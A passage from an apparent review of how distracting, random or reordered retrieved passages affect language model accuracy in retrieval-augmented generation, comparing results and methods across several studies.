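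Several of the same researchers then looked at whole prompts in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025). They used BM25 and the embedding retriever BGE, each with and without a reranker, on three datasets. They counted how often the top results included a hard distractor, meaning a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows these counts beside the model's accuracy with the passages in retrieval order.

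| Search method | Hard distractor in top 5 | Accuracy with top 5 | Hard distractor in top 10 | Accuracy with top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1% | 51.2% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| BM25 and reranker | 49.3% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 68.0% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| BGE and reranker | 52.7% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 70.2% |

With BGE, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top 10. The model may still have answered many of these questions correctly, so the figure doesn't support the paper's conclusion that such passages "degrade answer accuracy" in more than 60% of questions. The search methods that retrieved the most hard distractors also had the highest accuracy. A stronger retriever is still worth using despite the added distractors, because it finds the answer more often.

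The 60% figure also depends on the dataset and on *k*. With BGE and the reranker, it was 76% for both Natural Questions and PopQA, a dataset about obscure entities, but only 44.6% for TriviaQA. Averaged over the three datasets, it rose to 76% with 25 passages. The reranker made no difference at that length because it only reorders the retriever's top 25.

The low figure for TriviaQA suggests that these counts don't mainly reflect answers from memory. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 68.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly without passages, against 20.4% for PopQA. If memory were the main cause of high scores, TriviaQA should have had the most hard distractors, but it had the fewest.

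### Accuracy as the number of passages grows

Each passage added to a prompt may supply the answer or lead the model to a wrong one. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) plots accuracy on Natural Questions against the number of retrieved passages, *k*, for Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the retriever E5, accuracy rose at first and then either levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, it generally kept rising or fell only a little, even though E5 was better at finding the answer. E5's top 40 passages included one with the answer for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25. The paper reports the same pattern on PopQA.

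Jin and colleagues suggest that the stronger retriever's distractors are harder for the models to handle. The curves alone don't establish this, because they could differ even if both retrievers' distractors were equally harmful. Accuracy with *k* passages is

Acc(*k*) = R(*k*) · A₁(*k*) + (1 − R(*k*)) · A₀(*k*)

where R is the share of questions with an answer-bearing passage in the top *k*, A₁ is the model's accuracy on those questions, and A₀ is its accuracy on the rest. As *k* grows, R can only rise or stay the same. A strong retriever finds most of the answers early, so later passages add mostly distractors and length. A weak one is still finding new answers, which can make up for a fall in A₁.

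Suppose that going from a few passages to 40 lowers A₁ from 0.80 to 0.72 for both retrievers, while A₀ stays at 0.20. If R rises from 0.85 to 0.90 for E5, accuracy falls from 71% to 67%. If R rises from 0.55 to 0.73 for BM25, accuracy rises from 53% to 58%. Only the final values of R are measured, and the other numbers are invented. To separate these explanations, Jin and colleagues also ran a test with a fixed gold passage, in which E5's distractors lowered accuracy more than BM25's.

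Even a measured fall in A₁ wouldn't show that distractors caused it, because a larger *k* also makes the prompt longer and changes which questions count towards A₁. A question whose answer first appears at rank 30 is probably harder than one whose answer appears at rank 1. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length by replacing hard distractors with milder ones while keeping the number and length of passages fixed. Exact match rose by 6.0 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Distractors therefore cause some errors beyond those caused by the length they add, at least in these two very small models.

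A broader study found much less sign that accuracy falls at large *k*. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,500 questions with between 5 and 100 passages. For most models, accuracy generally rose with the number of passages. The researchers conclude that developers who can afford it can keep adding passages until the prompt is full. However, their main scores average results from BM25 and BGE, which could hide a fall that occurs only with the stronger retriever.

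Losses on individual questions also don't show up in the averages. Mistral-Large did worse with retrieval than without it, and on about 14% of questions its answers were worse than its closed-book answers. As *k* grew, models gained some correct answers and lost others. Cao and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be much higher if a system could always pick the best answer from those produced at the current *k* and all smaller values. Some of that gain is guaranteed, though, because picking the best of several attempts can't lower the score.

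*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports cases closer to Jin and colleagues' curves. In some settings, exact match and F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) fell even though more prompts contained the gold passage. Distractors and longer answers are both possible causes.

Some of the disagreement between studies may be noise. In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026) repeated earlier experiments with newer models and found that the choice of questions was a major source of variation, and that small sets of questions could hide or exaggerate the effects of passage order. They also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its limited range of questions and its use of language models as judges. When they used a real retriever, the effects of passage order and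 context length both depended strongly on retrieval quality and on the model.

This supports Jin and colleagues' point that the effect of adding passages depends on the retriever. It doesn't suggest that every system will show the same rise and fall, and most of the models in Cao and colleagues' study didn't. A developer choosing *k* would do better to plot the curve for their own retriever and model, with enough questions to make it stable, than to copy a value from a paper.

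### The order of passages in the prompt

Language models often make better use of text at the beginning or end of a long prompt than text in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that how well two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, used evidence still depended on its position and the length of the prompt. In a test on questions about images, *BERAG* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL did much better when the gold document was among the first four of 20.

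Jin and colleagues tried to exploit this pattern by putting the passages with the highest retrieval scores at both ends of the prompt. The passage at rank *i* of *k* goes to position (*i* + 1)/2 if *i* is odd and to position (*k* + 1) − *i*/2 if *i* is even. With five passages, the order becomes 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. Reordering made almost no difference when *k* was small. When *k* was large, it consistently improved accuracy for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, with both E5 and BM25.

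Cuconasu and colleagues found that the position of a distracting passage matters, as does the position of a passage containing the answer. They put one hard distractor among weak ones and moved it through ten positions. Qwen-2.5-7B should have abstained, but it answered 36% to 44% of the time when the hard distractor was near either end of the list and 28% to 34% of the time when it was in the middle. In one example, the question is when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the correct answer is 2002. The model answered 1996 when a passage about the Summer Games was last of five, but answered correctly when that passage was third.

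Cuconasu and colleagues then tried several ways of ordering the top 5 and top 10 passages from real searches. One scheme put the highest-ranked passages where the model made best use of relevant text, and another put them where distractors did the least harm. None was significantly better than random shuffling. They attribute this to the fact that answers and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so moving the top passages to a favourable position increases the influence of both.

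These results are compatible with Jin and colleagues' gains, because Cuconasu and colleagues used only 5 or 10 passages, and Jin and colleagues also found little benefit with short lists. With a long list, the low-ranked passages that fill the middle of the prompt are mostly weak distractors, so the prompt is more like the controlled tests in which position matters. Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, that the effect of position depended on the type of distractor and the total number of documents.

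The two studies also compared their schemes with different baselines. Jin and colleagues measured gains over the retriever's original order, which can be a weak baseline because it puts the top-ranked passage furthest from the question at the end of the prompt. In Cuconasu and colleagues' test with BGE, a reranker and five passages, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 68.5% with the original order, 71.0% with shuffling and 71.7% with the relevance-based scheme. The scheme therefore gained 3.2 points over the original order but only 0.7 over shuffling.

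Passage order may matter little even when *k* is large. Cao and colleagues compared the original, reversed and shuffled orders with up to 100 passages and found similar average accuracy, although they didn't test putting the best passages at both ends. Most models did slightly better with the reversed order, while GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the original. The best order also varied by question. *Rank4Gen* (2026) found that the choice and order of passages could change accuracy substantially even when every passage was relevant, and that a selection that worked well for one generator could work poorly for another.

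## Experiments that add distracting passages to a prompt

Accuracy can fall as a prompt gets longer for reasons other than distractors, and a controlled experiment can narrow down the cause. Researchers measure how often a model answers a question correctly from the gold passage alone, then add distractors and measure again. Every prompt contains the answer, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a retriever that missed it. For the Lincoln question, the model would first get only the biography, then the biography and the sentence about Robert.

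### Added sentences in reading comprehension

Experiments that add distracting text are older than RAG. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answer a question from a single Wikipedia paragraph. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph.

"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" added one sentence to the end of the paragraph each system had to read. A program first altered the question by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and some other words for their opposites. It then picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers fixed the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the correct answer. In one example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super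 Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, one system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

Adding a distracting sentence lowered the average F1 score across sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. This is close to a worst case, because Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences per question on each system and kept the one that led to the worst answer. A randomly chosen sentence did less damage, but it still lowered the BiDAF system's score from 75.5 to 45.7, compared with 34.3 for the worst sentence. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentences.

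When one of the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, although it could have copied one from anywhere else in the paragraph.

Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on the worst-case test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But it scored only 39.2 when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training. These were small networks built for one dataset, so their scores are weak evidence of how current language models would perform.

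### Retrieved passages beside the gold passage

Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) used real passages. For each of 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, they took the passages that the embedding retriever Contriever scored highest, dropped any that contained the answer, and put some of the rest in the prompt with the gold passage. The table gives Llama-2 7B's accuracy.

| Number of distractors | Gold passage last, next to the question | Gold passage in the middle | Gold passage first |
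|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | – | 45.9% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 22.7% | 26.4% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 18.0% | 23.5% |

Placing one distractor before the gold passage lowered Llama-2's accuracy by 13.6 points. With 18 distractors around the gold passage, its accuracy fell to 18.0%. Llama-2 was the most sensitive of the four models. One distractor before the gold passage lowered accuracy by 7.3 points for Falcon, 3.6 for MPT and 2.1 for Phi-2. The paper's text gives the largest drop from one distractor as 0.24, which would be 24 points, but its table shows 13.6. The 0.24 may be a relative drop, since 13.6 points is about 24% of Llama-2's original accuracy.

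When the gold passage is next to the question, the first distractor causes most of the drop in accuracy, and the next 17 lower it by only about 5 more points. In the other two columns, accuracy keeps falling. Some of that further decline probably comes from the gold passage's position in a long prompt, so the 18.0% reflects at least two effects. Even the 13.6-point drop isn't all due to the passage's topic, since a single random passage in the same place also lowered Llama-2's accuracy by several points.

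Cuconasu and colleagues tested whether a retriever trained on hard negatives would supply less harmful distractors by repeating the experiment with ADORE, which looks for new hard negatives throughout its training. Its distractors did slightly more harm than Contriever's. Llama-2's accuracy was 40.7% with one distractor, 38.2% with two and 36.3% with four, about 2 points lower in each case. The selection effect described earlier for rerankers would explain this. Because every prompt includes the gold passage, the experiment doesn't measure how well a retriever finds it, so the result doesn't show that ADORE would make a RAG system worse.

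*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Contriever and got almost the same results for Llama-2: 56.5% with the gold passage alone, 42.8% with one distractor before it and 18.0% with 18 distractors around it. This makes a coding mistake or a lucky sample unlikely. But the model, questions and prompt were the same, so any problem with that set-up would affect both experiments.

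The original set-up cut off answers after 15 tokens, and its prompt both demanded a very short answer and offered a code for "no answer". Llama-2 often returned that code even when the prompt included the gold passage. Some of its lost accuracy may therefore have come from needless abstentions rather than wrong answers caused by a distractor. Mazuryk and colleagues relaxed these settings only in their tests of random passages, where Llama-2's accuracy with the gold passage alone rose to 81.3%. It is therefore still unknown how much distractors would lower accuracy under better settings.

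An example in the original paper shows why a baseline without distractors matters. The question is who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. According to the gold passage, Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. With two distractors in front of that passage, Llama-2 answered "Han Solo". But it gave the same wrong answer with only the gold passage, so the distractors can't have caused the mistake.

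### Hard and weak distractors

Amiraz and colleagues ran the experiment on newer models, adding one distractor at a time, either hard (a distracting effect above 0.8) or weak (below 0.2). They put each pair of passages into the prompt in both orders. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on average on Natural Questions.

| Model | Accuracy with the gold passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
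|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Adding a hard distractor to the prompt lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and adding a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4. With a hard distractor, all three 3B models lost more than 11 points. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of wrong answers rose from 17.4% to 28.5%. The 70B model lost the least, although it was no more accurate than the smaller models when they were all given only the gold passage.

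These results are better evidence than the Llama-2 figures. The baselines are around 80%, so the models could do the task. The paper's worked examples use a prompt for "a single concise answer" that doesn't mention abstaining, so the lost points are more likely to be wrong answers rather than abstentions. The comparison between models is less certain, because the same passage can be a hard distractor for one model and a weak one for another. Each row of the table therefore probably covers a somewhat different set of passages.

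Trappolini and colleagues found the gap of 5 to 9 points mentioned earlier by giving models one passage that contained the answer and four distractors, either all weak or all hard. Llama-3.3-70B answered 90.3% of questions correctly with the weak distractors and 83.5% with the hard ones. The gap was largest for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 87.8% with weak distractors and 78.7% with hard ones. Both prompts contained five passages, so the number of passages can't explain the difference. They didn't test the models with the answer-bearing passage alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much either kind of distractor lowers accuracy compared with having none.

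Amiraz and colleagues found that replacing only one weak distractor with a hard one lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points, nearly as much as replacing all four does here. The second, third and fourth hard distractors seem to lower accuracy only a little more, much as in the first column of the Llama-2 table. The comparison is loose because the two studies chose and scored their questions differently.

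It may also fail for the most distracting passages. In another test, Amiraz and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B one passage containing the answer and the four most distracting passages that any of their methods could find. The model answered only 47.9% of questions correctly, compared with 60.1% when the prompt held ordinary search results that included an answer. Trappolini and colleagues measured 82.2% for the same model with four hard distractors. They had a language model judge the responses, while Amiraz and colleagues searched each response for the reference answer as a string. The two teams also used different methods to decide which passages contained the answer. Accuracy figures from different studies therefore can't really be compared, only the differences within each study.

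Jin and colleagues used the same design to compare retrievers. They went down each retriever's ranking, skipped passages that contained the answer string, and shuffled the rest with the gold passage. Accuracy generally fell for Gemma 2, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the number of distractors grew. E5's distractors lowered accuracy more than BM25's, which agrees with the ADORE result and extends it to larger models and longer prompts.

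An example from Jin and colleagues shows how rough the labels can be. The question is "The south west wind blows across Nigeria between?" and the reference answer is "Till September". E5's top distractor says that the wind arrives in southern Nigeria in February and reaches the north in June. This is a good distractor because it describes the right wind but gives the wrong months. BM25's top distractor, a passage about the Oron people of Nigeria, says that the rainy season there lasts from around May until September and that south-west winds bring heavy rain. Jin and colleagues label this passage "Not Related", but it comes close to answering the question.

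A string filter can't catch such a passage, because the words "till September" don't appear in it. Unlabelled answers make distractors seem less harmful than they are. E5 is better than BM25 at finding answers, so its distractors probably contain more of them. In that case, the true gap between the retrievers is larger than the measured one.

### Related topic or rival answer

Hard distractors do more harm than weak ones, but you can't tell from a distracting effect of 0.9 why a passage misleads the model. To get distractors with known properties, Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of passage. The first example in the table is theirs, and the other three are made up for the same question.

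| Type | Content | For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Something close to the question, without an answer to it | Robert Todd Lincoln was born on August 1, 1843 |
| Hypothetical | A different answer in an imagined or altered situation | In a novel about another America, Lincoln is born in 1812 |
| Negation | A wrong answer, denied | It is a myth that Lincoln was born in 1812 |
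| Modal statement | A wrong answer, hedged | Lincoln may have been born in 1812, though this is uncertain |

Modal statements had the highest average distracting effect of the four, and "related topic" passages the lowest. The ranking was similar across four datasets and seven models.

A plausible wrong answer probably does more harm than closeness to the topic. All four types are about Lincoln, but only the last three contain a rival answer to the question. Jia and Liang's error counts support this, since nearly all the wrong answers came from the one sentence that contained a fake answer.

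Some examples suggest that the rival answer also has to fit the question closely. For the question about which film has the song "On the Road Again", the "related topic" passage names two films, *The Soldier* and *Brokeback Mountain*, but connects them with other Willie Nelson songs. Its distracting effect was at most 0.34 on any of the seven models. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* mentions a film together with the right song, although it denies that they are connected. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer even when the prompt included the gold passage.

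Another question asks when the first airbag was put in a car, and the reference answer is "during the 1970s". One distractor says that in 1987 the Porsche 944 Turbo became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard. With this passage after the gold one, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 1987. Another distractor gives the dates of the airbag's first patents. It had a distracting effect of 0 on Qwen-2.5-7B, which answered correctly. But its effect on the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B was 0.95, and that model answered August 5, 1952, the date of a patent application. Both passages contain dates, but the larger model seems to need a closer match to the question before it uses a date as the answer.

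The ranking of types by Amiraz and colleagues calls for some caution because it uses distracting effect, which counts any answer as a failure to abstain. A model that reads "Lincoln may have been born in 1812" and reports that date has arguably found an answer in the passage, if a doubtful one. Passages that look like answers therefore score high almost by definition. Their test with the gold passage in the prompt pooled all the types, so it doesn't show whether modal statements also reduce accuracy the most in that setting.

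The labels don't always fit the whole passage either. A passage about the origin of "Roses are red", labeled as negation, denies that Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer wrote the poem. But it also asserts that the earliest romantic verses comparing flowers came from medieval French poetry, particularly the work of Pierre de Ronsard. That assertion misled Llama-3.1-8B, which answered that the poem came from Ronsard, when the reference answer was Edmund Spenser.

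The term "distracting" can also cover false text. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) tests a filter on three types of distracting document. One replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, another negates the correct statement, and the third, which the paper calls adversarial, moves the fact to a different subject. Only the adversarial type resembles the sentence about Robert, so results for a mixture of such types could mostly reflect how models handle contradictions.

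### Graded relatedness

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, come closer to separating the effect of a passage's topic from the effect of a rival answer in it. They used questions about a single fact, such as "In what city was Julius Erving born?" (Erving is an American basketball player, and the reference answer is New York City). They first recorded each model's answer without any passage, then gave the model one of three kinds of passage, none of which stated where Erving was born.

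In the paper's example, the *unrelated* passage is about C. J. Bonaparte, who lived in Baltimore. The *partially related* one joins a real paragraph about Erving to an unconnected description of Baltimore. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the *related* passages, which tie Erving to Baltimore in some other way, for instance through a memorable game he played there. All three types mention the same wrong city but differ in how closely they link it to Erving.

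The models then chose between their own earlier answer, the wrong answer and "I'm not sure". For questions from PopQA, the table shows how often they chose the wrong answer, followed by how often they were unsure.

| Passage | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini Pro | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 8.2% / 9.0% | 5.5% / 72.3% | 5.3% / 74.2% | 72.2% / 5.6% |
| Partially related | 8.5% / 15.3% | 10.0% / 59.2% | 5.9% / 58.8% | 85.1% / 0.9% |
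| Related | 15.0% / 9.2% | 22.5% / 28.3% | 10.3% / 45.3% | 83.5% / 0.9% |

For GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, adding a paragraph about Erving barely changed the share of wrong answers, but linking him to Baltimore nearly doubled it. The paragraph affected GPT-3.5 Turbo somewhat, and the link affected it much more. On a second dataset, EntityQuestions, these three models also made far more errors with related passages than with partially related ones. Llama-2 chose the wrong answer so often, even with the passage about Bonaparte, that its results are of little use for judging the effect of relatedness.

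This supports a narrower version of the reading. A candidate answer alone or text about the right person alone does little harm, but a candidate connected to that person does much more. However, Wu and colleagues also found that similarity to the question, as scored by Contriever, rose from one level to the next, so the passages became closer to the question's topic as the connection grew stronger. The related passages were also synthetic, and some contained invented events.

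A cleaner test would vary only whether the passage contains a possible answer. For example, one prompt could include "Robert Todd Lincoln was born on August 1, 1843" and another "Robert Todd Lincoln was born in Springfield". Both sentences are about the birth of the same wrong Lincoln, but only the first has a date that a model could give as the answer. None of these studies made that comparison, so the case that rival answers cause the errors is good but not conclusive.

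### When no passage contains the answer

Wu and colleagues' experiment also shows what can happen when retrieval fails. These prompts contained no gold passage, and the model had already answered without help. Adding one related passage made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to the wrong city on 22.5% of PopQA questions. The models' original answers weren't always correct, but the passage didn't justify changing them.

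Models also gave up their original answers by abstaining instead of choosing a wrong one. After an unrelated passage, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose "I'm not sure" 72.3% of the time and kept its original answer on only about 22% of questions. After a related passage, it kept about 49%. Related passages therefore produced more wrong answers but fewer abstentions. Which kind of passage does more harm depends on what the system is meant to do. An abstention is a failure if the model should answer from memory when the search fails, but it is the right result if the model should rely only on the documents.

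Errors fell sharply when Wu and colleagues added a supporting passage to the prompt, using the model's own account of the fact. With one related distractor, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the wrong answer 22.5% of the time without the supporting passage and 1.7% with it. With the supporting passage and three distractors, the rate was 5.5%. Llama-2's error rate with the supporting passage rose more, from 11.8% with one distractor to 42.4% with three.

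The multiple-choice format inflates these numbers because it shows the model the wrong answer a second time. When the models wrote free-form answers to the same prompts with three distractors, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered wrongly 2.7% of the time and Llama-2 14.1% of the time. These figures are more relevant because most RAG systems use free-form answers.

Amiraz and colleagues' results suggest that distractors can stop a model from using much of what it learned in training. With five highly distracting passages and no answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16.4% of Natural Questions correctly. Zhang, Bi and colleagues had measured a closed-book accuracy of 36.2% for the same model on that dataset. The two samples of questions differ, and Amiraz and colleagues instructed the model to answer from the passages, so not all of the gap comes from distraction. But on TriviaQA, fine-tuning with distractors from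 *other* questions raised the model's accuracy from 39.8% to 68.9% when no passage contained the answer. That fine-tuning couldn't have taught the model the TriviaQA answers, so it must have learned many of them earlier.

False passages, a separate problem from distracting ones, can also override a model's knowledge. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that even one incorrect passage among three made GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 abandon answers from their own knowledge more often.

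### From controlled mixtures to real searches

Fixed-gold experiments use combinations of passages that a search engine might never return. Most prompts contain exactly one passage with the answer, and the researchers pick distractors that strongly mislead the model. A real search may find no passage with the answer, or it may find several, which would probably protect the model.

Hard distractors would lower Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy in real searches by very roughly 5 points. A hard distractor lowered the model's accuracy by 8.7 points, and in the measurements of real searches described earlier, about 63% of the top-10 lists from the retriever BGE contained at least one passage that was hard for this model. The estimate assumes that each of those lists loses the same 8.7 points. The true figure could be lower, because other passages in the list may repeat the correct answer, or higher, because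 many lists contain more than one hard distractor.

Most of the questions also have short factual answers, such as a name or a date. These are easy to score, but a distractor can easily supply a rival answer of the same type. An explanation of why a contract is void or how a drug works can't be replaced by swapping one word. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested questions that require facts from several passages. One distractor lowered answer quality by 13.5% when the question required three facts and by 14.4% when it required four, and a second distractor caused a sharper drop. Questions that required only two facts were even less resilient. Distractors can therefore harm answers that depend on several facts too, although the answers in this test were also fairly short.

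These experiments are also limited by the models they tested. Most have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and the largest commercial ones, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are more than two years old. Larger models did better, but a single hard distractor still lowered the 70B model's score by 5.9 points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors also cause failures in newer models trained to reason before they answer.

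## Comparisons with random passages and with length alone

Adding a distractor to a prompt also makes the prompt longer and can move the gold passage further from the question. Either change could lower accuracy by itself. To separate these effects from the effect of the topic, researchers repeat the experiment with the same number of random passages in the same places. The harm due to topic is then roughly

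Acc(gold + *n* random passages) − Acc(gold + *n* distractors)

For the Lincoln question, this means comparing the biography plus a list of Android versions with the biography plus the sentence about Robert.

### How much of the loss comes from the topic

In their 2024 experiments, Cuconasu and colleagues ran both versions. Their passages were all about 100 words long, so the two kinds of prompt had similar lengths. With only the gold passage, Llama-2 7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy when they added four passages.

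| Position of the gold passage | Accuracy with random passages | Accuracy with distractors | Points lost with random passages | Further points lost with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the question | 52.2% | 38.0% | 4 | 14 |
| In the middle | 40.0% | 28.6% | 16 | 11 |
| Farthest from the question | 31.1% | 27.5% | 25 | 4 |

When the gold passage was next to the question, distractors lowered accuracy by 18 points, mostly because of their topic. When it was farthest from the question, distractors lowered accuracy by 29 points, but random passages lowered it by 25, so attributing the whole drop to the distractors' topic would overstate the topic's effect about eightfold.

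Llama-2 was unusually sensitive to the position of the gold passage. With that passage in the farthest position, four random passages lowered Phi-2's accuracy by 3.5 points and four distractors lowered it by 14.2, so most of Phi-2's loss from distractors came from their topic. For Falcon, the topic accounted for about half of the loss.

The comparison with random passages also lowers the estimate of how much harm a single distractor does by being on topic. One distractor before the gold passage lowered Llama-2's accuracy by 13.6 points, but one random passage lowered it by 7.8, so the topic accounts for about 6 points of the drop. With 18 passages, accuracy was 18 points lower with distractors than with random passages. This gap grew largely because random passages stopped lowering accuracy. Llama-2's accuracy rose from 48.6% with one random passage to 58.6% with 14, slightly higher than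 with the gold passage alone.

### The claim that random text helps

The best-known result of the 2024 paper is that random passages can raise accuracy by up to 35%. This is a relative increase, measured with search results in the prompt instead of a guaranteed gold passage. Llama-2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four passages from Contriever, and 25.3% with 15 random passages placed before those four, a gain of 6.6 percentage points.

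Accuracy rose even when the added text was uninformative or meaningless. In the same test, Reddit posts raised it to 27.9%, and strings of random words raised it to 26.3%. Random words can't help answer a question, so the gain must come from how the extra text changes the model's processing or the form of its output.

Cuconasu and colleagues suggested an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens in its input. The entropy of attention measures how evenly the model spreads this weight. Earlier research had linked very low entropy, or "entropy collapse", to degenerate output. Cuconasu and colleagues found that entropy tripled when they added random passages to the gold passage, but they didn't consider the question settled. A longer prompt gives the model more tokens to spread its attention over, so some increase would be likely even if the higher entropy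 did nothing to improve the answers.

In an early replication, *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B five gold passages per question and added five others, ranging from very similar to the question to entirely unrelated. No mixture beat the gold passages alone. However, they put the added passages after the gold ones, next to the question. Llama-2 had also lost accuracy in that arrangement, so the result is weak evidence against a benefit from random text at the start of a prompt.

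Leto and colleagues also found no sign that passages closer to the question do more harm. Accuracy was 50.7% with the gold passages alone, 49.9% with added passages from around ranks 5 to 10 of the search results, and 49.2% with added passages from around ranks 95 to 100. These differences are within the margin of error. Five gold passages may protect a model better than one. They also describe the added passages only as "non-gold", so some may have contained the answer.

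### How the prompt produced the effect

Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the benefit of random passages under the original settings, then changed the settings one by one, including the five-token limit in the instruction, the code for "no answer" and the 15-token cut-off described earlier. The original software also gave chat models the prompt as plain text, without the chat template that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

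Under these settings, random passages lowered the accuracy of Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 but raised Llama-3-8B's from 14.6% with the gold passage alone to 67.9% with 14 random passages. Llama-3's low baseline was largely an artefact of placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". With only the gold passage, 73.6% of its outputs contained such text, and 98.5% of those were wrong, accounting for about 85% of its errors. Random passages made these outputs less common, which made the model appear to read better.

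Adding the chat template reversed the result. Llama-3's accuracy was 67.5% with the gold passage alone and 35.1% with 14 random passages. Many outputs began with "The answer can be found in Document" and the document's number and title, and reached the 15-token limit before giving the answer. Random passages therefore appeared to raise accuracy by 53 points without the template and lower it by 32 points with it.

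Raising the limit to 100 tokens didn't remove the benefit. Adding 14 random passages still improved Llama-3 by 3 points and Llama-2 by 14 points. Without random passages, about half of Llama-2's wrong outputs included the code for "no answer", sometimes after an attempted answer. Mazuryk and colleagues then removed that code and the five-token limit from the instruction. The table compares the original settings with this final version.

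| Model | Original, gold passage only | Original, 14 random passages added | Revised, gold passage only | Revised, 14 random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

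With the revised settings, 14 random passages slightly lowered the accuracy of every model. Part of the higher baseline may come from lenient scoring, because a 100-token output is more likely to include the reference answer by chance. A different revised prompt, which let models reply that they were unsure, gave less consistent results. Llama-2 lost 5 points with 14 random passages, while Qwen2.5 gained 2.

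The original study compressed its models to 4-bit precision, and Mazuryk and colleagues write that the benefit of random passages persists at higher precision. Their results support this for MPT, but Llama-2 fell from 60.9% with the gold passage alone to 53.6% with 14 random passages. The table above gives 61.0% for what seems to be the same test with random passages. With either figure, Llama-2 shows no clear benefit at higher precision.

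Part of the original claim also remains untested under the revised settings, because Mazuryk and colleagues used them only with a gold passage and random ones, whereas the 35% figure comes from search results. Needless refusals and truncated answers probably inflated that figure too. Contriever's top four passages contained an answer string for 47.8% of questions, but Llama-2 answered only 18.7% correctly, so many of its errors could be of these two kinds.

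The 14-point gap between random passages and distractors for Llama-2 might also shrink under the revised settings. The 5- to 8-point gap between hard and weak distractors in Amiraz and colleagues' experiments is a better guide to the effect of topic.

### Length without distraction

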